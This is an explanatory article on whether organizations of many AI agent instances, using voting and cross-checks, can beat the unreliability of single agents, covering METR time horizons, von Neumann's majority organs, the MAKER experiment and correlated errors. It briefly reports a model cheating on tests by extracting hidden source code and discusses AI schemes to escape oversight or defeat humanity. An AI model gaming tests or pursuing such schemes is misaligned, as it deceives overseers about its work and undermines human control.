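# Organizations of many AI instances as a remedy for unreliable individual agents

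## The claim that an organization can be more reliable than its members

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in repeated steps towards a goal, using tools and the results of its earlier steps. Most agents today run on a language model, which reads and writes text in small units called tokens. Developers also measure a model's usage in tokens. One running copy of the model is an instance. Each instance has its own context, which is the text it can read when it acts, and the context has a maximum length. An AI organization is a group of instances that work towards one goal, with some division of work or authority. In the simplest kind, a few instances answer the same question in parallel. More elaborate ones have reviewers, managers, and units that make some decisions on their own.

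A single agent that makes occasional errors will usually fail at a task with thousands of dependent steps. Several writers have claimed or implied that an organization of such agents could still succeed, which would make it more reliable than any of its members. Reliability here means the probability of completing a whole task correctly. Human institutions make the idea somewhat plausible. For example, a bank can balance its books even though every clerk makes mistakes. It is an open question whether the same is true of copies of a language model, and answering it requires first establishing how unreliable the individual agents are.

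### How small errors ruin long tasks

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes all n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. For a 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps, its error rate must fall from 1 in 100 steps to about 1 in 1,440. For a 99% chance, it must fall to about 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of the original rate.

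In real work, an error can often be corrected before it ruins the task. A programmer who mistypes a variable name, for example, sees the program crash and fixes it, losing a minute rather than the whole project. Most of the evidence on how well agents recover from errors in this way comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

To measure what it calls an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of success rate against human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running tracker, defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it crosses 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent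 can manage, not how long it can work unattended.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord saw a simple pattern in METR's early data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a human would need. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard rate. A constant hazard produces exponential decay, as with a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon T50 becomes the agent's half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is

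2^(−t/T50).

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.322, of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability divides the length by about ten. Ord read the model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which one failure causes the whole task to fail, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. He claimed only a rough fit, on one suite of tasks.

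Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its tracker in May 2026, provides a test of Ord's formula. METR put the model's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, and from 16 hours the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the measured 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. The prediction is too high by two thirds, and the gap may be wider because 16 hours is a lower bound.

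This one model is weak evidence. METR derives both horizons from the same fitted curve and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. But the model's result differs from the constant-hazard prediction in the usual direction. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, where a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

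Newer 50% figures are less certain. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder reports estimates from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes its numbers from The Information, the update puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. If that means 40 hours at 50% reliability, Ord's formula still gives only about 35 minutes at 99%.

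### Does the failure rate change along the way?

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a result from Hamilton (2026). Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which a second parameter, k, lets the hazard fall over time (k below 1) or rise (k above 1). k was below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for humans. A falling hazard means that agents do better than the half-life predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, and anyone who needs 99% reliability is limited to the shorter ones. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and the estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. METR's type of curve, drawn through Mythos Preview's two points, reaches 99% at about four minutes. A Weibull curve through the same points reaches it at about two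 minutes, and the constant rate gives about fourteen.

Even the falling hazard may be an artifact of averaging across tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that when each task has its own constant hazard, the average across tasks can look like a declining hazard. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the successes that remain at long durations come from easy tasks, where the hazard is low. METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

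Zhao therefore looked at repeated runs of the same task. Under a constant hazard, two successes at one length should be as likely as a single success at double the length. For the five frontier models in METR's older data set, a single success was already that unlikely at less than double the length, which suggests that the hazard rises as the task goes on. In the newer data set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The inference also rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and the same pattern could appear if human time is only a loose measure of some tasks' difficulty.

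This dispute matters to anyone designing an organization. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, and the task is instead split into sixteen one-hour pieces, each given to a fresh instance, with no checking between them. If each piece behaves like a separate one-hour task, a constant hazard leaves the chance of success at 50%. With k at 0.6, it drops to about 12%, because each new instance starts in the early period, when failure is most likely. With k at 1.5, where a lone agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes, it rises to 84%. Dividing the work could therefore help or hurt even without reviewers, and the horizon curves are not enough to determine which.

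Companies' records of their own work also help measure the problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If tasks in the second group are typically twice as long, a constant hazard would have predicted 21%, so success again falls more slowly than the half-life implies. Success rates are still low, though. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Benchmark trends would suggest lengths more than thirty times greater. Some of that gap arises because METR measures task length by how long its human testers take,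 and they are slower than people who do the job daily because they lack the same background.

### Why an organization might close the gap

Arguments about AI risk often depend on systems that plan better than people do. A scheme to acquire money or escape oversight is a long task with dependent steps, and a system gains no power from a plan it cannot carry out, so unreliability provides an accidental safety margin. Organizing many instances is one proposed way to overcome that unreliability. If this works, tests of single agents, such as METR's, understate what many instances of the same model can do together. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of the tasks in its original paper involves interacting with other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes.

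In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known name, collective superintelligence, which he defined as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. He added that collectives do best on problems whose parts members can solve in parallel and verify independently, a condition people tend to leave out when they repeat the definition.

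Holden Karnofsky's "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022) argues that AI systems could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, because there would be enough copies to rival a country. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Dwarkesh Patel's "What fully automated firms will look like" (2025) describes how an automated company could be organized. It could copy its best engineers, along with their tacit knowledge, and run enough copies of its chief executive to apply the same judgment in every team.

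Karnofsky and Patel both argue mainly from quantity. More instances increase throughput, the amount of work done in a given time. A thousand instances can solve a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in an hour, but METR rightly declines to call that a 1,000-hour task, because no problem depends on another. Quantity also raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time will, over five independent attempts, succeed at least once 97% of the time and all five times only 3% of the time. The 97% helps only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Developers have begun to publish the stricter figure, which counts only success on every attempt. OpenAI says that its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on one spreadsheet-and-report test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT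 Work* (2026).

### Six premises

The claim that many instances can form a reliable whole depends on six further assumptions. A small panel of voters requires fewer of them than a deep hierarchy does.

1. Errors are independent enough for a majority to outvote them. Voting means giving the same step to several instances and taking the answer that most of them return, the method behind a 2025 experiment in which instances got through a million-step puzzle without a mistake. Correlated errors, mistakes that several instances make on the same step more often than chance would produce, defeat it. The third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time is a warning, because more copies of GPT-5 would presumably have failed them as well.

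2. Something can recognize an error once it has happened. A cross-check is any examination of one instance's work by another instance, a test or a reference program. It has to catch real faults without throwing out too much good work.

3. The work can be divided. Decomposition splits a task into parts that instances can do separately. Some projects allow it for long stretches, as when parallel instances at Anthropic wrote a C compiler; in others each fix exposes a problem that only makes sense to whoever made the last one.

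4. Instructions survive delegation, and whoever receives them can adapt them to what they find. In a hierarchy a planner splits and assigns the work and a worker carries out an assigned part. The planner cannot foresee everything. Armies answer this with mission command, in which a superior states the purpose and limits of a task and the subordinate chooses how to do it.

5. Coordination costs less than it gains. Sharing work takes time and tokens, and it creates errors of its own, such as two instances that each assume the other has handled something. All of this counts as coordination cost.

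6. The collective pursues the goal that people set for it. Members may each do their part correctly while the whole drifts towards something nobody asked for, and an organization that met the other five premises would then carry out the wrong task very dependably.

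## Parallel copies and voting

Designers of early computers also had to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how far voting could help. He presented the work in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in 1952 and published it in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

### Von Neumann's majority organs

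Von Neumann imagined a machine made of simple components he called organs. Each organ receives yes-or-no signals and sends out one of its own, which is wrong with some small probability ε. In a long chain of organs, errors build up until the output carries no information. One of his examples is a memory cell that keeps a signal by passing it back to itself. If the cell errs on 1% of cycles, the signal has only a 57% chance of being correct after 100 cycles.

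His remedy starts from the majority organ, which has three inputs and repeats whatever signal at least two of them carry. An engineer builds the machine three times, gives all three copies the same input, and connects their outputs to a majority organ. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3q²(1 − q), and all three are wrong with probability q³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

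3q² − 2q³.

If each copy makes an error on 1% of steps and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies would be wrong on about 0.03% of steps. In a task of 1,000 steps that must all be correct, voting at every step would raise the chance of success from 0.004% to about 74%.

The 74% also assumes that the votes are always counted correctly. In von Neumann's machine, the majority organ that counts them can fail too. If it fails with probability ε and each copy is wrong with probability q, the error rate is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³), which can't fall below ε. When the copies and the organ each fail 1% of the time, the output is wrong 1.03% of the time, so voting doesn't improve that step. But repeated voting can stop errors from accumulating over many steps. If ε is below one sixth, the error rate settles at roughly ε + 3ε² however long the chain is. For organs that fail 8%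 of the time, it settles a little above 10%. If ε is one sixth or more, the output eventually becomes no more reliable than a coin toss, despite the voting.

The limit of one sixth applies to the most favorable wiring. Von Neumann's proof that this kind of voting works for an arbitrary machine requires ε to be below 0.73%, and his construction roughly tripled the number of organs with each extra step. A chain of 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10^76 organs, somewhat more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

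He then found a design that needs fewer components, called multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of many wires. The machine treats a bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and as "no" if at most 7% do. After each operation, the bundle passes through a restoring organ. The simplest restoring organ splits each wire into three, shuffles the resulting wires, and sends them in new groups of three through majority organs. If those majority organs work perfectly, a bundle with 21% of its wires wrong comes out with about 12% wrong. The shuffling is needed because wires split from the same source share its errors, while the majority formula assumes that errors are independent.

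Multiplexing works only if ε is below 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, bundles of 1,000 wires malfunction about 3% of the time, and bundles of 10,000 about 3 times in 10 billion, according to corrected figures in a later edition. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 wires per bundle to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural network theory, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

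### Condorcet's condition

Language-model agents have an advantage here, because an ordinary computer program can count their votes with a negligible error rate. How reliable each voter must be then follows from the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to a group choosing by majority between two options, one of which is correct, when each member votes independently and has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding members makes the group less likely to be right, so a single voter is better than a larger group.

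If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. If each is right 40% of the time, the same panels are right 35% and 2% of the time. When there are many possible wrong answers, a large vote can succeed even if each voter is right less than half the time, because the correct answer only has to be more common than any particular wrong one.

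A panel of three is still too small for very long tasks. At a 1% individual error rate, it would get about 300 steps in a million wrong. A larger panel at every step would make fewer errors, but it would waste most of its votes on steps where everyone agrees. *EMS* (2026) describes a procedure that needs fewer votes, in which agents vote one after another and stop once the remaining votes could no longer change the result. In a panel of three with 1% errors, the first two votes would settle about 98% of the steps.

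### How MAKER works

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took sequential voting much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested MAKER, a system from Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, the best models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero soon after that.

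MAKER gives each agent a single move to make. The agent's prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The agent replies with the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next agent's prompt. No agent sees the reasoning behind earlier moves, so a long history cannot confuse it, but a wrong position would mislead every later agent.

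To prevent this, MAKER samples several replies for each move and stops when one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose an agent gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that puts the right answer k ahead produces one that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins the vote. At 99% accuracy, the odds are 99 to 1 with k = 1, about 9,800 to 1 with k = 2, and about 970,000 to 1 with k = 3.

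A task with s steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every vote. With equal accuracy and independent errors at each step, the probability is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s).

For a million steps at 99% accuracy, the formula gives these results:

| Required lead, k | Chance of an error in one step | Chance of completing the task | Expected model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 million |
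| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 million |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 votes to 4 adds a third to the number of votes and turns probable failure into near-certain success. Each additional vote of lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times longer at the same overall reliability. The required k thus grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Every step needs roughly k votes, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s. The votes on one step can run in parallel, so the running time grows only in proportion to s.

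Less accurate agents can work too, but they need more calls per step. At 90% accuracy, k = 8 gives about a 98% chance of completing a million steps, with ten calls per step. At 60%, even k = 40 gives only a 91% chance, with about 200 calls per step.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites MAKER as support for its prediction that splitting a task and cross-checking each part stops errors from building up. It calls the match only structural. Its theory covers checks that never approve a wrong answer, but a MAKER vote can approve one.

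### Why one step per agent?

Suppose each agent instead made m moves before a vote. A reply would be right only if all m moves were right, which has probability p^m. Its most likely rival is a sequence with one particular mistake, which has probability (1 − p)p^(m−1). The odds between these two are the same as before, so a lead of k is just as convincing. But most replies now match neither of them and are wasted. Apart from small changes in the required k, the expected cost per step rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1), which grows exponentially with m. At 99% accuracy, the factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per agent, about 150 for 500, and about 23,000 for 1,000.

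This calculation assumes that the vote compares whole sequences. It doesn't show that agents decide better when they see only one step, and for some tasks they decide worse.

### Discarding suspicious replies

Before counting replies, MAKER also rejects any that are too long or in the wrong format and samples new ones. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. Early experiments suggested that agents that broke the format had often become confused about the puzzle as well, so MAKER does not use a program to repair badly formatted answers, as many developers would. In one very long reply, an agent treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 was on top of it. It found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one, and kept reworking the problem until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

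Discarding replies requires extra calls. If a fraction v of replies passes, the expected number of calls is divided by v, so the rule is worthwhile only if the remaining replies are sufficiently better. Length was a good warning sign in this experiment. Replies under about 700 tokens were wrong roughly once in 1,000 times, and longer ones about once in ten. Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It helped mainly by reducing correlated errors.

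### A million moves without an error

For the main experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. They first estimated each candidate model's error rate on a random sample of moves and calculated what the full run would cost. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, was the cheapest proprietary option. Some reasoning models made fewer mistakes and so needed fewer votes, but their higher price outweighed the savings. Under the formula, a 95% chance of success required k = 3. The researchers discarded replies longer than 750 tokens.

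MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so the difficult steps added very little to the total cost. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with k = 3 and about 35% with k = 2. The result is therefore consistent with nearly independent errors.

To check whether errors were independent, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step was wrong both times. This is encouraging, but each run probably contained only about ten errors, so there was little opportunity for overlap. The result is compatible with a true rate of repeated failures as high as about 3 in 10,000, or some 300 steps in the full puzzle.

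The full run was a stricter test, and it revealed correlated errors. If errors were independent and equally likely, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they counted long replies and repaired the badly formatted ones. The discarding rule removed some of these steps.

Filtering could not remove every confused reply, because such a reply can be short and well formatted. Step 10,241 took 18 rounds, far more than any other. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some agents read one of the stacks upside down, took disk 14 to be on top, and moved disk 13 there instead. The published examples show two versions of this mistake. Both contain the same illegal move, but one version's new position has disk 13 at the bottom of the stack and the other's has it at the top. MAKER compares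 the move and the position together, so it counted these as different answers, which split the wrong vote. The correct answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. The vote would have been harder to win on a step where confused agents all wrote down their mistake in the same way.

### How far does the result extend?

Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi to find out whether a system of language models can carry out a very large number of dependent steps. Making millions of model calls may seem pointless when a few lines of code can solve the puzzle, but they reply that the solution was never the goal, and that they chose the puzzle because it allows an exact test. It is a good test of error correction. However, the fixed rule that determines every move, and so makes the short program possible, also makes the task unusually suitable for voting.

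The prompts gave the agents the rule, which was to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and otherwise make the only legal move that left it in place. Cognizant's announcement of the result, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes MAKER as executing a known plan and lists idea generation, planning and verification as the next things to work on. Each agent also received the disk positions and the previous move, which were all the other information it needed. An engineer who takes over a half-finished project rarely gets such a complete description. Because the right move was known at every step, the researchers could measure the error rate in advance and choose k accordingly.

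Counting votes was also easy because a program could check whether two answers were identical. But two correct computer programs or legal opinions will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether two answers are equivalent. That would bring back von Neumann's problem of the unreliable majority organ. If each step depends on one final judgment by a model that errs 1% of the time, voting among the other agents cannot reduce the step's error rate below 1%.

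A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids this by having agents vote on the judgments too. Meyerson and colleagues had agents split a multiplication problem into two simpler problems and propose a way to combine the results. Other agents then voted for one of the proposed splits, and the system repeated the process on each part. Agents also voted on the combined answers. Every vote was for an item on a list, so a program could still count the votes exactly. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, the system solved every tested product of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This goes beyond the Hanoi experiment because the agents had to plan the decomposition themselves, but multiplication still has one correct answer and well-known ways of dividing it up.

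*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a similar design for business tasks. A manager program breaks the work into a tree of dependent tasks, and several different language models attempt each one in parallel. The design relies on their answers being independent, which is harder to arrange for business decisions than for disk moves.

Voting seems to help much less when agents work through a whole task before anyone compares their answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) simulated majority votes over repeated runs of agents on 200 multi-step tasks. Voting improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier work on questions answered in one turn. Agents that took a wrong action early often committed to a wrong approach, and repeated runs ended in the same wrong answer. Depending on the model, runs consistently agreed on a wrong answer in 5.5%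 to 10% of tasks.

Voting at every step catches some of these mistakes before they spread, but it has failed on a puzzle much shorter than MAKER's. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two blocks of n colored pieces on a row of squares by sliding and jumping them. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As with MAKER, the prompt supplied the strategy, each agent made one move, and an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. OpenAI's o4-mini completed the puzzle in 76% of runs with n = 11 (143 moves), 16% with n = 12 (168 moves), and none with n = 13.

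Pushkin and Abbé traced the failures to a few hard steps. The models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on the hard ones. More votes make the outcome on those steps worse, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. If an agent is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it must lead by ten. One such step is enough to ruin the whole task, however reliable the others are. Pushkin and Abbé did not test MAKER's discarding rule, but they doubt it would catch errors that a model makes consistently and confidently.

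Their own method, LEAD, has agents plan eight moves ahead when the first votes on a move disagree, starting from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards plans that contradict the moves already made, then takes a vote on the disputed move. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few steps later, which may reveal the mistake to the agent. With o4-mini, LEAD solved 100% of the puzzles at n = 11, 56% at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13. But it looks ahead only after a disagreement, so it accepts a wrong move if every agent chooses that move in the first vote.

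## Whether copies of one model make the same mistakes

On the hard moves of Checkers Jumping, most copies of o4-mini made the same mistake, so extra votes made the wrong move more likely to win. Voting helps less when copies share mistakes more often. Two instances make independent errors if a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. If each errs on 1% of steps, both err on 0.01% of steps when their errors are independent, and on more when their errors are correlated.

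### What shared errors cost

Suppose each copy gets 1% of steps wrong, and a tenth of those errors are common to all copies. Every copy then gives the same wrong answer on one step in 1,000, so majority voting can't bring the error rate below 0.1%, however many copies vote. The table gives the chance of completing 1,000 steps when each is decided by majority vote.

| Copies voting on each step | All errors independent | One error in ten common to all copies |
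|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% |
| No limit | 100% | 37% |

In this example, the correlation between any two copies' errors is only about 0.1, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Shared errors must be rarer in longer tasks. For an even chance of completing a million steps, copies can share an error on at most about 7 steps in 10 million.

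Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several components that should back each other up. If two pumps share a power supply, both stop when it fails, and so would a third. In the simplest engineering model, the beta-factor model, a fixed fraction of each component's failures comes from such causes, as in the example above.

With copies of a language model, the common cause of errors is the model itself. Given the same prompt, each copy draws its answer separately, so their errors on any one step are independent. Their errors are correlated across steps because some steps are much harder for the model than others. A mistake by one copy suggests that the step is hard. With enough votes, the winner is the answer the model is most likely to give, so voting can't reduce the error rate below the share of steps on which that answer is wrong.

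### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced the same problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a vote among the programs decides each output. This method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption.

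Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write, without communicating with each other, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a program's output differed in any bit from that of a reference program. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

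Keeping the programmers apart did not make their programs' failures independent, because they all worked on the same problem and found the same parts difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and no others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

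Researchers drew different lessons from the result. Littlewood and Miller argued that deliberately using different development methods could make failures less alike. Bishop emphasized ambiguities and omissions in the specification, which mislead everyone who works from it. Hatton later argued that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are correlated. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that high costs and reduced gains have confined the method to a few fields that need very high reliability.

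AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, so Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 versions, and 48 passed the initial tests. Of these, 27 never failed on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault appeared in programs written in different languages and by different agent systems. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs wrongly measured the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

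Voting still helped. Across all possible groups of three programs, a majority vote failed an average of 131 times per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the method. The result is less impressive given that majority votes would have failed less than once per million inputs if the programs had failed independently. Much of the gain also came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged 173 failures.

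### How often language models fail together

Repeated samples from one model are even more alike. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks. The models had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to math problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite a common misconception. Li and Hai assumed that each vote depends on a hidden score, part of which all voters share, and estimated how strongly the scores were correlated. For repeated samples of one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, compared with about 0.6 for models from different families. A vote among three samples of one model was hardly better than a single answer.

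Li and Hai also derive the error rate that remains when an unlimited number of equally good voters decide by majority. If each voter is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the remaining error rate is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1% individual errors, this gives 0.13% for a correlation of 0.6 and 0.56% for 0.84. The chance of completing 1,000 steps would be at most 26% in the first case and 0.4% in the second. These numbers are only illustrative, because correlations measured on difficult test items may not apply to easy steps.

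Models can also all fail on the same question more often than the correlations between pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint from the company KAIKAKU, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. Every model was wrong on 17 problems (5.2%). A vote can only return an answer that at least one model gave, so no vote among these models could exceed 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.1% of problems. With only 17 such failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

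When Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each of them right. Without the answer options, there were ten that no model got right. In a large pool, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests can underestimate how often all models fail together in real work, where steps rarely come with a list of options.

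### Do stronger models agree more?

A vote is safer if the models that fail give different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

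Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that similarity rose with accuracy among 130 models. Their measure of similarity uses the probability each model assigns to every option and corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the rise in similarity.

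Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible. Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate the trend, since accurate models would tend to agree on a correct answer that the key counts as wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 tested models missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option from the nine available. A widespread misconception or a faulty answer key could explain that.

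Evidence from programming suggests the opposite. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models attempt 224 contest problems and found that the stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests. They measured how many standard deviations the overlap between two programs' failures was above chance. This measure has a lower maximum when the programs fail different numbers of tests. With ten tests, two programs that each fail five can score as high as 3, but a program that fails one and a program that fails five can score at most 1. A strong model can therefore look distinctive beside a weak one even if the weak one fails all the same tests and more. The trend in the multiple-choice results is clear, but it may not hold for open-ended work.

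### Agents that make identical choices

Copies can also cause trouble by making the same choice, even when each choice would be harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game together at the same moment. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and give it any name. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could pick any subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

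In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. An organization that starts many attempts to explore different approaches may therefore get far fewer approaches than attempts.

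The most damaging case involved a job queue for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. This is weaker evidence of conformity than the branch names, because people competing for a scarce resource without rules might also flood it. Anthropic reports no comparison with people. It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model.

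### Making the voters different

Using different models is the most obvious remedy. Nogueira and colleagues measured the gain from voting among programs as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The share was 44% for groups of three or five programs from different models. When all the programs came from one model, it was 27% for groups of three and 24% for groups of five. Changing the programming language helped slightly.

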